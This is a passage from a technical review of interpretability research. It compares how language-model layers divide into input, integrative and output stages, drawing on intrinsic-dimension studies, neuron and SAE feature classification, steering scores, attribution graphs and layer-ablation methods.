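CKA and the four statistics all change at about the same depth. This agreement is weaker evidence than five independent measurements would provide, because all five depend on the matrix $J_\ell$. CKA and effective dimension depend only on $J_\ell$ and $W_U$, so computing them requires no text once the lens is built. In the early layers, the J-lens vectors occupy a small subspace, so every token's score depends on the same few numbers and the lens has little ability to single out a word. This alone could explain much of the low accuracy and low kurtosis in those layers.

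The averaging in the J-lens may also contribute to the late boundary. Ostrow and colleagues showed that the lens is biased towards content with a consistent effect on later positions. This bias should weaken towards the output, where $J_\ell$ approaches the identity. Some of the late fall in persistence could therefore come from the lens, but much of it must be real, because the next word usually changes from one position to the next.

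The early boundary also depends on the choice of lens, since the logit lens begins to show unspoken intermediate concepts only at about L62. Neither L62 nor L38 can be assumed to be where the model starts to represent these concepts.

The boundaries are also less precise than they look. Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 evenly spaced layers, about four percentage points of depth apart. A change "at L38" could therefore have happened anywhere between L33 and L38, and only two of the sampled layers come after L92. The researchers warn that the sampling makes the blocks look sharper than they are, and that some models have more gradual transitions or smaller blocks inside the large ones.

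### Intrinsic dimension

Measures that use no lens do not depend on $J_\ell$. One of the best studied is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally without losing much information. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even though it sits in three-dimensional space. For a language model, each point is the activation that one text produces at a given layer, so the intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which texts differ at that layer.

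In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) estimated intrinsic dimension from the ratio between each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. If the density of points is roughly constant nearby, the share of points with a ratio above $x$ is $x^{-d}$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. For example, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points in one dimension, but for only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

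Most of their results concern proteins and images, not text. In ESM-2, a family of models trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, intrinsic dimension peaked in the first third of the layers, at about 20 in the smallest model and 32 in the largest. It then fell to between 5 and 7 for more than half of the network, and rose near the output to about its value at the input. In the two larger versions of Image GPT, which predicts pixels, intrinsic dimension peaked early, fell to a minimum of about 22 about 40% of the way through the network, and later formed a second, shallower peak.

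The most abstract information appeared in layers where the representations had low dimension. Valeriani and colleagues measured what fraction of a protein's nearest neighbours were its distant evolutionary relatives. In ESM-2, the fraction was about 0.8 in the layers where dimension plateaued at a low value, but only about 0.4 in the last hidden layer. In Image GPT, neighbours shared an image category most often near the minimum in dimension. The researchers compare these models to an autoencoder, with early layers expanding the data, middle layers compressing it into an abstract form, and late layers decoding it.

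The late change is relevant to output features because it can be measured without a lens. In the larger ESM-2 models, consecutive layers on the plateau shared over 90% of each protein's nearest neighbours. The neighbours changed substantially again in the last layers of both model families, which Valeriani and colleagues attribute to reconstructing the output. But ESM-2 is trained to recover its own input, so models that predict the next word may not return to an input-like state as it does.

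Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, ran a much fuller test on text, using five 32-layer language models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B. The inputs were 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. At every layer they recorded the activation at the last token, the only position with access to the whole sequence. Their estimator extends the two-neighbour method to more distant neighbours, because noise can hide the true dimension at very short distances.

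All five models had a marked peak in intrinsic dimension, though even the peak values were far below the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. In four of the models, the peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak seems to depend on the model processing language, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the tokens, and in Pythia it grew during training.

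Cheng and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict properties of a sentence from its activations. Around the start of the peak, probes became worse at recovering the sentence's length. Within the peak, probes reached or came near their best accuracy for grammatical order, whether a word fitted its context, and whether events came in a plausible order.

Accuracy on those three tests mostly stayed high in later layers. Accuracy at detecting which particular words were in the input had fallen sharply, but it tended to recover after the peak. The researchers suggest that the model encodes specific words again as it prepares its prediction. If so, late layers add information about words while keeping the abstract information that earlier layers extracted. That fits a changing mixture of features better than a complete replacement of one kind by the other. However, a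 probe only shows that information is present, and later layers might not use it.

### High or low dimension for abstract content

Valeriani and colleagues found that meaning appears in the low-dimensional valley after the peak in intrinsic dimension, while Cheng and colleagues found it at the peak itself. The disagreement extends to text, since in a preliminary test on Llama-2-70B, Valeriani and colleagues found that sentences with the same sentiment were most often neighbours at the first minimum in intrinsic dimension.

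Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to differences in method. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions in a sequence and checked whether nearest neighbours had the same label. Cheng and colleagues used only the last position and trained probes. A trained probe can detect one property among many, but nearest neighbours share a property only if it strongly affects the overall distance. Information could therefore become available to a probe during the peak but dominate distances only later, once other differences have shrunk. Both observations could then be correct, and the layer where meaning appears would depend on how a later component uses it.

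Earlier work found that activations from a language model's middle layers predict brain responses to language better than those from its output layers. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) found that how well a layer predicts these responses closely tracks its intrinsic dimension. They offer initial evidence that this relationship comes mainly from how models combine words into larger meanings, not from next-word prediction. They also found that the first of their two phases, which they call composition, occupied fewer layers as training went on, so the boundary between the phases can move within a single model.

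### Entropy, task performance and synergy

Entropy can measure how widely activations spread, but different versions of it change differently with depth. *Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) uses prompt entropy, which measures how evenly the token vectors of a single prompt spread over different directions and is zero if they all point the same way. The paper reports that in transformers that predict the next element of a sequence, for both text and images, this entropy dips in the middle layers, forming a bottleneck.

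*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite trend with another measure, the entropy of binary features across texts. The researchers recorded Llama 3.2-1B's activations on 262,144 sentences from the Pile, at fixed positions from the first token to the 1,024th. They trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and position to extract the features, and found that entropy at a given position was higher in deeper layers.

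These results are compatible because one measure compares tokens within a prompt and the other compares different texts at the same position. The activations for a prompt's tokens could become more alike as they incorporate shared context, while the activations for different prompts move further apart. The same distinction may explain how the middle layers can have both low prompt entropy and high intrinsic dimension. Neither entropy profile is enough to identify a workspace or a set of output features.

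A more practical comparison is how well each layer's representations work as inputs for other tasks. Skean and colleagues found that middle layers often do better than the final layer. In *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), the best middle layer beat the last one by at least 2% in average accuracy across three architectures on a collection of text-embedding tasks. This would be expected if the last layer loses general information as it specialises in predicting the next token. But comparing the best of many layers with a single fixed one favours the middle layers, and with a 2% gain, most of the useful information is still available in the last layer.

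Synergy is closer to the idea of an integrative feature. Two signals are synergistic if together they provide information that neither provides alone. For example, you have to see both of two coins to know whether they landed the same way up. Signals are redundant if each provides the same information. According to Gurnee and colleagues' summary, Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues used integrated information decomposition, which separates synergistic from redundant information, and found a "synergistic core" in the middle layers, with more redundant layers on either side. They also connect this result to global workspace theory. The finding supports the idea that middle layers combine information, and it doesn't depend on whether that information can be put into words. However, the method doesn't measure direct effects on token scores, so it can't show that the redundant late layers consist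 of output features.

### Blending two countries

Instead of comparing layers on ordinary text, Gurnee and colleagues also tested how each layer handles an ambiguous input. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' token embeddings:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the input is purely country B, and at $\alpha = 1$ purely country A. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. For each one, the researchers increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and recorded the activation $h(\alpha)$ at the blended token in every layer. They measured how far it had moved along the line from the pure-B activation to the pure-A activation, which can be written as

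$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h(\alpha)-h(0)\big)\cdot\big(h(1)-h(0)\big)}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}.$$

This share is 0 at one end and 1 at the other by construction, and calculating it doesn't involve the J-lens.

In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about L38, it switched abruptly between values near 0 and 1. This difference could have been an effect of averaging, so the researchers looked at individual sentences, using the blend that was most ambiguous on average for each pair. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. By the middle of the workspace range, they clustered near 0 and 1, so the activations for most sentences mainly represented one country.

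The result is the best evidence from this model that something other than the lens changes in this region. It agrees with work by Janiak and colleagues, who blended inputs in a similar way and, according to Gurnee and colleagues, found regions where middle-layer activations barely change, with sharp boundaries between them.

The change is more gradual than a single boundary at L38 suggests. Gurnee and colleagues measured the transition width, the increase in $\alpha$ needed to take the share from 10% to 90%. A strictly proportional response would have a width of 0.8. The measured width fell steeply from about L21 to L42, so much of the sharpening happened in layers that the lens-based measures assign to the early block. When the input was unambiguous, the J-lens also began to show the country names within a few layers, well before L38, though it did not show them for the most ambiguous blends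 until L38. The lens can therefore read some content in the early layers, at least when that content is a word the model has just read.

The J-space component of the activations sharpened somewhat earlier than the rest. About halfway through the model, most of its shares were close to 0 or 1, while many of the remaining component's shares were still near 0.5. In later layers, both components had settled on one country, so the sharp response is not unique to the J-space.

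Global workspace theory predicts a sudden commitment of this kind when content enters the workspace, but ordinary amplification can produce a similar curve. If each layer squares the odds in favour of the stronger country, a 60:40 blend goes from odds of 1.5 to 2.25 after one layer, about 5.1 after two and about 25.6 after three. The stronger country's share is then 96%, even though all three layers applied the same operation. A sharp response shows that the model has resolved the ambiguity by some depth, but not that it has passed the result to many other processes. Blended embeddings also don't occur in normal text, so early layers may just be moving an unfamiliar input towards a familiar word.

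### Boundaries in other models

Converting the results to relative depth makes it possible to compare models, although the measures still differ.

| Model | Measure | Depth of the main change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | J-lens statistics | About L38 and L92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blended countries | Transition narrows from about L21 to L42 |
| Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B | Intrinsic dimension | Peak from about L20 to L63 |
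| OPT-6.7B | Intrinsic dimension | Peak from about L53 to L72 |
| ESM-2 (proteins) | Intrinsic dimension | Peak in the first third, then a plateau until a late rise |
| Image GPT, larger versions | Intrinsic dimension | Minimum at about L40, between two peaks |

The L38 boundary in Sonnet falls well inside the peak for four of the text models and before the peak begins in OPT. The edges of the peaks depend partly on convention. Cheng and colleagues place the end at the first inflection point after the maximum, and the start at the last earlier layer where dimension is at least as high as at that endpoint. They also found a second peak near the output in every model, usually smaller than the first but just as high in OLMo. Llama-2-70B had three peaks in the preliminary test by Valeriani and colleagues, which doesn't fit neatly into a three-block division.

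*Does Representation Matter?* found that measures of representation quality changed markedly in the middle layers of Pythia but stayed more stable in Mamba, which processes sequences without attention. The size of the change in the middle layers may therefore depend partly on architecture. Among the transformers, OPT's late peak seems to reflect a real difference in processing, because its probes for grammar and meaning also reached their best accuracy in later layers.

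Cheng and colleagues found that models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the average prediction error. They suggest that a model that finishes analyzing the input sooner has more layers left to refine its prediction. But the 15 data points come from only five models, each tested on three collections of text, and OPT's unusually late peak could strongly affect the correlation.

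## Classifying individual neurons and features by their connections

A statistic for a whole layer combines thousands of features, so it can't show whether the layer contains two kinds of feature or one kind with varied effects. Examining components one at a time gets closer to an answer. A component affects the model's output only if the unembedding or a later component reads what it writes to the residual stream.

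### What late neurons do to token scores

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, sorted neurons by their output weights. For a neuron with output weights $w_{\text{out}}$, the product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ approximates its direct effect on each token's score. They calculated this product for neurons in five copies of GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, each trained from a different random starting point, to distinguish recurring patterns from accidents of one training run.

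Many neurons in late layers fell into one of three types. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a small, coherent set of tokens, such as the whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set, such as tokens that contain an opening bracket. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two; one raised the scores of all tokens that begin with a space and lowered the scores of the rest.

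The distribution of these effects is enough to sort the neurons automatically. For a prediction neuron, the distribution has high kurtosis because the effects on a few tokens are far from the rest, and positive skew because those effects are above the rest. For a suppression neuron, it has high kurtosis and negative skew. A partition neuron affects most tokens, so the distribution has high variance.

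Prediction neurons became steadily more common from about halfway through the model, until a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. The pattern was almost identical in all five copies and largely the same in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a useful check because GPT-2, like Gemma-2, embeds and scores tokens with the same matrix, which could have produced some of the pattern. Some of the rise in prediction neurons could still come from the measure, because $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ misses the effects that earlier neurons have through later layers.

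Suppression neurons also show that the text that activates a neuron can be a poor guide to its effect. A neuron that lowers the scores of years activates far more often when the next token is a year, so someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would probably conclude that it predicts years. The researchers suggest that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens together produce a better-calibrated estimate.

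Many newer models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream. The product can be strongly negative, so a neuron whose output weights promote certain tokens can suppress them instead. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) therefore multiplies the skew by the cosine between the neuron's two input weight vectors. If those vectors point the same way, both readings tend to have the same sign and the neuron has the effect its output weights suggest, whereas opposite vectors reverse that effect.

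### Neurons that favour no particular word

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 medium that had almost no direct effect on any token, although its weights were among the largest in the model. This was odd, because training penalises large weights and a last-layer neuron has no later layer to influence. They proposed that the neuron affects the output through the final normalisation.

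Entropy neurons can make a model less confident without changing its answer. Suppose the final vector has a part of length 3 that $W_U$ turns into token scores, and an entropy neuron adds a part of length 4, at right angles to it, that has no effect on those scores through $W_U$. The vector's length rises from 3 to 5, so normalisation shrinks every score to 60% of what it was. If the top token's score was 3 above the runner-up's, it is now 1.8 above. Because probabilities depend exponentially on scores, the odds between the two fall from about 20 to 1 to about 6 to 1, while the order of the tokens stays the same.

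Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested this mechanism in GPT-2 Small. They fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the normalisation free to adjust and once with its scale frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but a substantial one for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of the effect on the loss.

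They also found that the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small write almost entirely into about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and that $W_U$ barely responds to those dimensions. The same group identified entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, as well as a second type, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the model's prediction towards or away from one based only on token frequencies.

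An entropy neuron fits the definition of an output feature, since it acts only on the next-token scores. But the usual measurement doesn't identify it as one, because the product of its output weights and $W_U$ is almost zero. A flat direct effect is therefore not enough to classify a neuron or feature as integrative.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found some neurons that act on attention heads rather than on words or confidence. Attention heads often put all their attention on the first token of the text, whose vector contributes very little, and this in effect turns the head off. The neurons control how much a head does this. In one case, deleting a layer-4 neuron's contribution reduced a layer-5 head's attention to the first token and made the head's output larger.

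| Neuron type | Effect when active | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises a small set of related tokens | Increasingly after the halfway point |
| Suppression | Lowers a small set of related tokens | Mostly in the last layers |
| Partition | Raises one large group and lowers the rest | Later layers |
| Entropy | Shrinks or widens all score differences | Last layer, plus an opposing neuron one layer earlier |
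| Token frequency | Shifts scores according to how common tokens are | Last layer |
| Attention deactivation | Turns an attention head off | Example in layer 4 of 24 |

Stolfo and colleagues studied confidence-related neurons only in the last MLP block, to exclude interactions with later blocks, so their results are little evidence about earlier layers. The evidence for the other types covers only a minority of neurons. In one copy of GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had a counterpart in the other copies that reliably activated on the same inputs. A neuron's closest counterpart tended to be at a similar depth, which supports the claim that certain functions belong to certain depths. But Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues concluded that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a model's behaviour, and later work mostly classifies SAE features instead.

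### Input and output scores for SAE features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each SAE feature one score for its tie to the input and another for its tie to the output. Both start from the same list $L$, the 20 tokens that come out on top when the logit lens reads the feature's decoder row. For the input score, the researchers take sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token where it peaks in each. With $T$ as the set of those tokens,

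$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}.$$

The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's strength by ten times the largest activation that any feature had on that prompt. They then find the token from $L$ that ranks best in the model's prediction. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens,

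$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}.$$

In practice, the rank hardly affects the output score. With a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, as in Gemma-2, a rank of 100 lowers the score by only 0.04%, so the score is very close to the probability that steering gives to the highest-ranked token on the list.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, input scores fell to near zero and output scores rose. Between these two ranges, both scores were low, and Arad and colleagues suggest that these middle-layer features may play intermediate roles.

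The low scores in the middle layers are only weak evidence for integrative features. If the logit lens can't read a feature's direction, $L$ will be a list of unrelated tokens. The feature won't peak on those tokens, and steering with it won't promote them, so both scores will be near zero whatever the feature does. Replacing the logit lens with the J-lens would help separate features that the logit lens can't read from features that are tied to neither input nor output tokens.

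The output score also includes indirect effects, since the steered activation passes through all the later layers. One feature in layer 8 had variants of the word "primary" at the top of its list, an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers steered with it very strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". So the feature affected the output through later layers that predict what follows "primary". It is an input feature by their scores but an integrative one under the definitions used here. By contrast, a layer-22 feature for "hair" had an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

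Several of the features with two high scores behaved like the "primary" feature. Steering with a feature for "contact" made the model repeat "lenses", presumably because the two words often occur together. The feature's list of 20 tokens happened to include "lenses", which raised its output score. Otherwise, it would have looked like an ordinary input feature.

### How well the output score predicts steering

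The researchers claim that features with high output scores are better for steering, which means pushing a model's text towards a concept. On Gemma-2, keeping only features that scored at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens per generated text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Depth doesn't explain all of this increase, because the filter also raised the average within the later layers, from about 0.8 to a similar level. But the score and the measure of success both count tokens from the same list, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

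AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is more independent. It grades steered answers on whether they include the concept, read fluently and follow the instruction. Wu and colleagues had found SAE features to be poor at steering, and Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over those published results. But their own rerun without a filter also scored well above the published results, so the filter accounts for only part of the improvement.

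| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, published by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Compared with the rerun, filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The smaller gain at layer 31 makes sense if a larger share of features there already act on the output. Choosing the right features is still hard when several are used together. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that no existing method improved consistently as it added more of its top-ranked features.

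### Describing a feature from both sides

Automated labelling systems usually show a language model the texts that activate a feature and ask it for a description. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) adds two other sources of evidence. VocabProj captures the feature's direct effect by listing the tokens that its direction most promotes and suppresses through $W_U$. TokenChange captures the direct and mediated effects together by amplifying the feature on 32 random prompts and listing the tokens whose scores change most.

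In the input test, a model wrote sentences that should or shouldn't activate a feature according to its description. In the output test, a judge read three sets of steered text and picked the one that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Descriptions from activating texts did better on the input test, and the other two kinds generally did better on the output test. For SAE features in Gemma-2's residual stream, the judge was right 49% of the time with descriptions from activating texts and 57% with VocabProj. Combining the sources gave the best results overall.

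One feature shows why classification needs to consider both what activates a feature and which words it promotes. It activated mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it promoted words about war, which suggests that it is for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". It is hard to place in either class because it both represents information about the context and promotes particular words.

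TokenChange came close to VocabProj on the output test for those Gemma-2 features, scoring 55%. If mediated effects were large for most features, one might expect TokenChange to score higher than VocabProj. But both scores are averages over layers, and the two methods' lists could differ widely in the middle of the model while agreeing near the end. Comparing a feature's two lists layer by layer would be an easy way to estimate how much of its effect is mediated.

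### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the clearest worked example of both types in one computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Unless the model has memorised the answer, Austin, it must work out that the state is Texas.

To trace the model's steps, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP blocks using 30 million sparse features. They substituted it for those blocks, kept the original attention patterns fixed, and added error terms to correct for differences between its output and the original's. They then drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features and whose edges show how much one feature contributes to another. They removed the weak connections and grouped related features by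 hand.

In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then together activate "say Austin", which raises the score of the answer. The model also uses a shortcut alongside this two-step path.

The researchers tested the graph by intervening in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model output other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model's output became "Sacramento".

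| Feature group | What activates it | What it affects | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | The city's name in the prompt | The Texas features | Integrative, close to the input |
| Capital | The word "capital" | The "say a capital" features | Integrative, close to the input |
| Texas | The Dallas features | Which capital the model names | Integrative |
| Say a capital | The "capital" features | Capitals in general, and "say Austin" | Mixed |
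| Say Austin | Texas and "say a capital" together | The token "Austin" | Output |

"Texas" is a good example of an integrative feature, because the swap changes the answer to a word that isn't either state's name. "Say a capital" is harder to classify. Its name suggests that it directly promotes a whole class of words, which would make it an output feature, but it also feeds the later "say Austin" group. Inhibiting it made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital, but the loss of either effect could explain that result.

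The labels are not independent evidence, because calling a feature "say Austin" already classifies it as an output feature, even though the researchers chose the labels before running the interventions. The graph also omits how attention heads come to attend to particular positions. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present this case as one of the successes. The strongest evidence is that the interventions changed the model's answers, since some of the measured effects on other features follow automatically from how the interventions work.

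### Which directions later MLP blocks amplify

An attribution graph identifies the later features that respond on one prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines the weights instead, to estimate how widely the model could use a direction in general. Its measure, the MLP gain of a direction $v$ at layer $\ell$, is

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v)\rVert}{\text{median}_u\,\lVert \text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(u)\rVert},$$

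where $u$ ranges over random directions of the same length. A gain of 1 means that the next MLP block responds to $v$ no more strongly than to noise. For J-lens vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain was near 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle and fell again in the last few. The output directions of individual neurons stayed near 1 throughout.

We would expect this result if later computation uses middle-layer word directions but mostly doesn't use late ones. However, the J-lens favours directions that later layers respond to, so some of the high gain comes from the method itself, and random directions are a weak baseline. A stricter control would use directions that influence the final layer just as strongly without favouring any particular word.

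Counting individual neurons gives a similar result. The researchers divided SAE features into six equal-sized groups, each covering a different range of alignment with the J-space, and found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. By chance, about 17% of the neurons would match best with a feature from any given group. In the early part of the middle block, up to 42% matched best with a feature from the most aligned group and only 6% with one from the least aligned. Matches with output weights peaked later in the block. The researchers take this to mean that many neurons read these directions as soon as the directions have content, while most writing to them happens later, as the model prepares its response.

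### Attention heads that relay J-lens vectors

The researchers also looked for attention heads that carry J-lens vectors between positions. What a head copies depends on a matrix $W_{OV}$, which combines the weights that read a vector at one token with the weights that write it at another. The researchers scored each head on how much it amplifies J-lens vectors and whether it preserves their identity. A head that turned the "Mars" direction into something closer to "Venus" would score poorly on preserving identity, even if its output were strong.

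The top 1% of heads in the middle block stood out clearly on both scores. No comparable group existed for the output directions of neurons, or for J-lens vectors that the researchers had rotated at random. The rotated vectors are a good control because they keep the same angles between them and differ from the real ones only in how they line up with the model's weights. These relay heads are the paper's main evidence for broadcast across positions, which global workspace theory requires.

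To find out what the heads do, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero and compared the result with the effect of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Relay heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens words that remain, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the predicted next token changes | 5% | 2% |

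These numbers alone don't establish the researchers' conclusion that the heads act on the contents of the J-space and not directly on the output. Removing the relay heads lost 33% of the lens words, against 14% for random heads, or about 2.4 times as many. It also changed 2.5 times as many predictions. Relative to random heads, the damage to the output was therefore about as large as the damage to the lens words. The absolute figures differ so much partly because a list of 25 words is easier to disturb than a single top prediction.

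A second test is better evidence that the relay heads have a specific function. When the researchers planted a concept in the model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought, it normally named the concept in 54% of trials. Removing the relay heads cut this to 9%, while removing random heads didn't reduce it. In this task, the model needs to carry the concept from the user's message to its reply, so these heads appear to matter most when content has to move between positions.

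### Peaked features that aren't about to speak

Much of this evidence depends on sorting SAE features by how closely they align with the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this by passing each feature's decoder direction through the J-lens and calculating the excess kurtosis, κ, of the resulting token scores. A high κ means the direction points mainly towards a few words.

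Most features in a dictionary of a million had a low κ. Many of those with the lowest κ tracked syntax and bookkeeping. One activated on the loop variable in code that counts down, another on the first digit of a page range in a citation, and a third on section headings in academic papers. Their top J-lens words were unrelated to these roles. The paper interprets them as low-level features that a model needs to process text but does not need to share widely.

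The features with a high κ included both motor features, which activate just before a particular word and promote it, and features that activate whenever a concept is relevant. One of the second kind, a feature for numerical limits, had a κ of 20.9, higher than 99.9% of features, and its top words were forms of "limit" in several languages. Yet it was most active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to output "limit".

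To separate the groups, the researchers labelled a feature as motor if the actual next token in the text was among its top ten J-lens words in more than 10% of its strongest activations. After they removed the motor features, the share of the dictionary above the κ threshold peaked at about 15% in the middle block.

The 10% cut-off is a convention, and it measures co-occurrence rather than causation. A feature for limits might pass it on a mathematics textbook because the word "limit" is common there, but fail on other texts even if its direct effect on the score of "limit" were the same. The measure would be more informative if the researchers also deleted each feature and checked whether the score of the next token fell directly or only through later layers.

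The poems in Lindsey and colleagues' study show the same problem within a single computation. Before writing the second line of a couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", at the line break. At the end of the line, separate "say rabbit" features promoted the word. Changing the planning features affected the final word only when the researchers did so at the line break. If a lens produces "rabbit" at both positions, its output doesn't show which features plan the word and which promote saying it.

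A peaked effect on the vocabulary is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to be an output feature. Entropy and token frequency neurons act on the output without favouring a few words. The "limit" feature does favour a few words, even though the model is not about to produce them.

### Matching features across layers

So far we have treated each feature as belonging to one layer, but a direction written in layer 10 may still be in the residual stream at layer 20. SAEs trained separately on the two layers will each have an entry for it, with nothing to show that the entries represent the same feature.

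Feature-flow studies match each feature to the most similar decoder row in the SAE for the layer below. A close match suggests that the feature persisted. If there is no close match, comparing the feature with SAEs trained on the attention and MLP outputs can show which block introduced it. The method needs no text, but it can lose track of a feature whose direction drifts. If a direction has a cosine of 0.9 with its match in the next layer, and each change is independent of the last, the cosine across ten layers is about 0.35.

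A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several layers at once. It computes a single set of feature strengths from all of them and then reconstructs each layer separately:

$$z = \sigma\Big(b_{\text{enc}} + \sum_\ell x_\ell W_{\text{enc},\ell}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = b_{\text{dec},\ell} + \sum_i z_i\, W_{\text{dec},\ell}^{(i)}.$$

Feature $i$ has one strength but a different decoder row at each layer. The length of each row shows how much the feature contributes at that layer, and the rows may point in different directions. However, a crosscoder can merge two steps of a computation into one feature. If "Texas" features in later layers were active exactly when "Dallas" features were active in earlier ones, a single crosscoder feature could represent both, and the inference from city to state would look like one feature persisting across layers.

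Features that persist across layers are hard to divide by depth. Suppose a feature keeps the same direction through the model and always has a direct effect of 1 on some word's score, and each remaining layer responds by adding 0.3 to that score. The mediated effect is 3 with ten layers left, or 75% of the total, and 0.3 with one layer left, or 23%. Classifying features by their larger effect would make this one integrative in the middle of the model and an output feature near the end, though only the number of remaining layers has changed.

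Counting features layer by layer has a related problem. If 15% of features align with the J-space at each of ten layers, they could be ten different sets or the same set counted ten times. Matching features across layers would let researchers follow a single feature's mediated share through later layers and compare its fall with what the number of remaining layers predicts. It would also show how many late output features have no counterpart in the middle layers. If most "say Austin" features first appeared in the last part of the model, that would favour the view that there are two kinds of feature, but if most were continuations of earlier ones, it would be simpler to place all features on a single scale.

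## Removing and reordering whole layers

Sorting features one at a time covers only a small part of what a layer does. A cruder method is to remove a whole layer and measure how much worse the predictions get. The model still runs when a layer is removed because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the next layer simply receives the vector that the missing layer would have received. Researchers also swap neighbouring layers, run a layer twice, or give several layers the same input and average their outputs. They usually don't retrain the model, so the remaining layers can't adapt.

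The damage is the difference between the new predictions and the original ones. One measure is how often the top token stays the same. Another is the KL divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

### What the damage can show

Skipping a layer removes what it adds to the residual stream and also changes what every later layer computes, so the damage combines the layer's direct and indirect effects. Skipping a late layer may cause great damage because that layer directly affects the token scores, while skipping an early layer may do so because every later layer depends on its output.

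Low damage is even harder to interpret. Suppose the right answer would trail the runner-up by 1 without three particular layers, each of which adds 2 to its score. With all three, it leads by 5. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 3 and the same top token, so each layer looks dispensable, but removing all three gives the wrong answer. Later layers may also compensate for a missing one, as in the self-repair experiments described earlier. And removing a layer that matters only for rare inputs will barely change the average damage over ordinary text.

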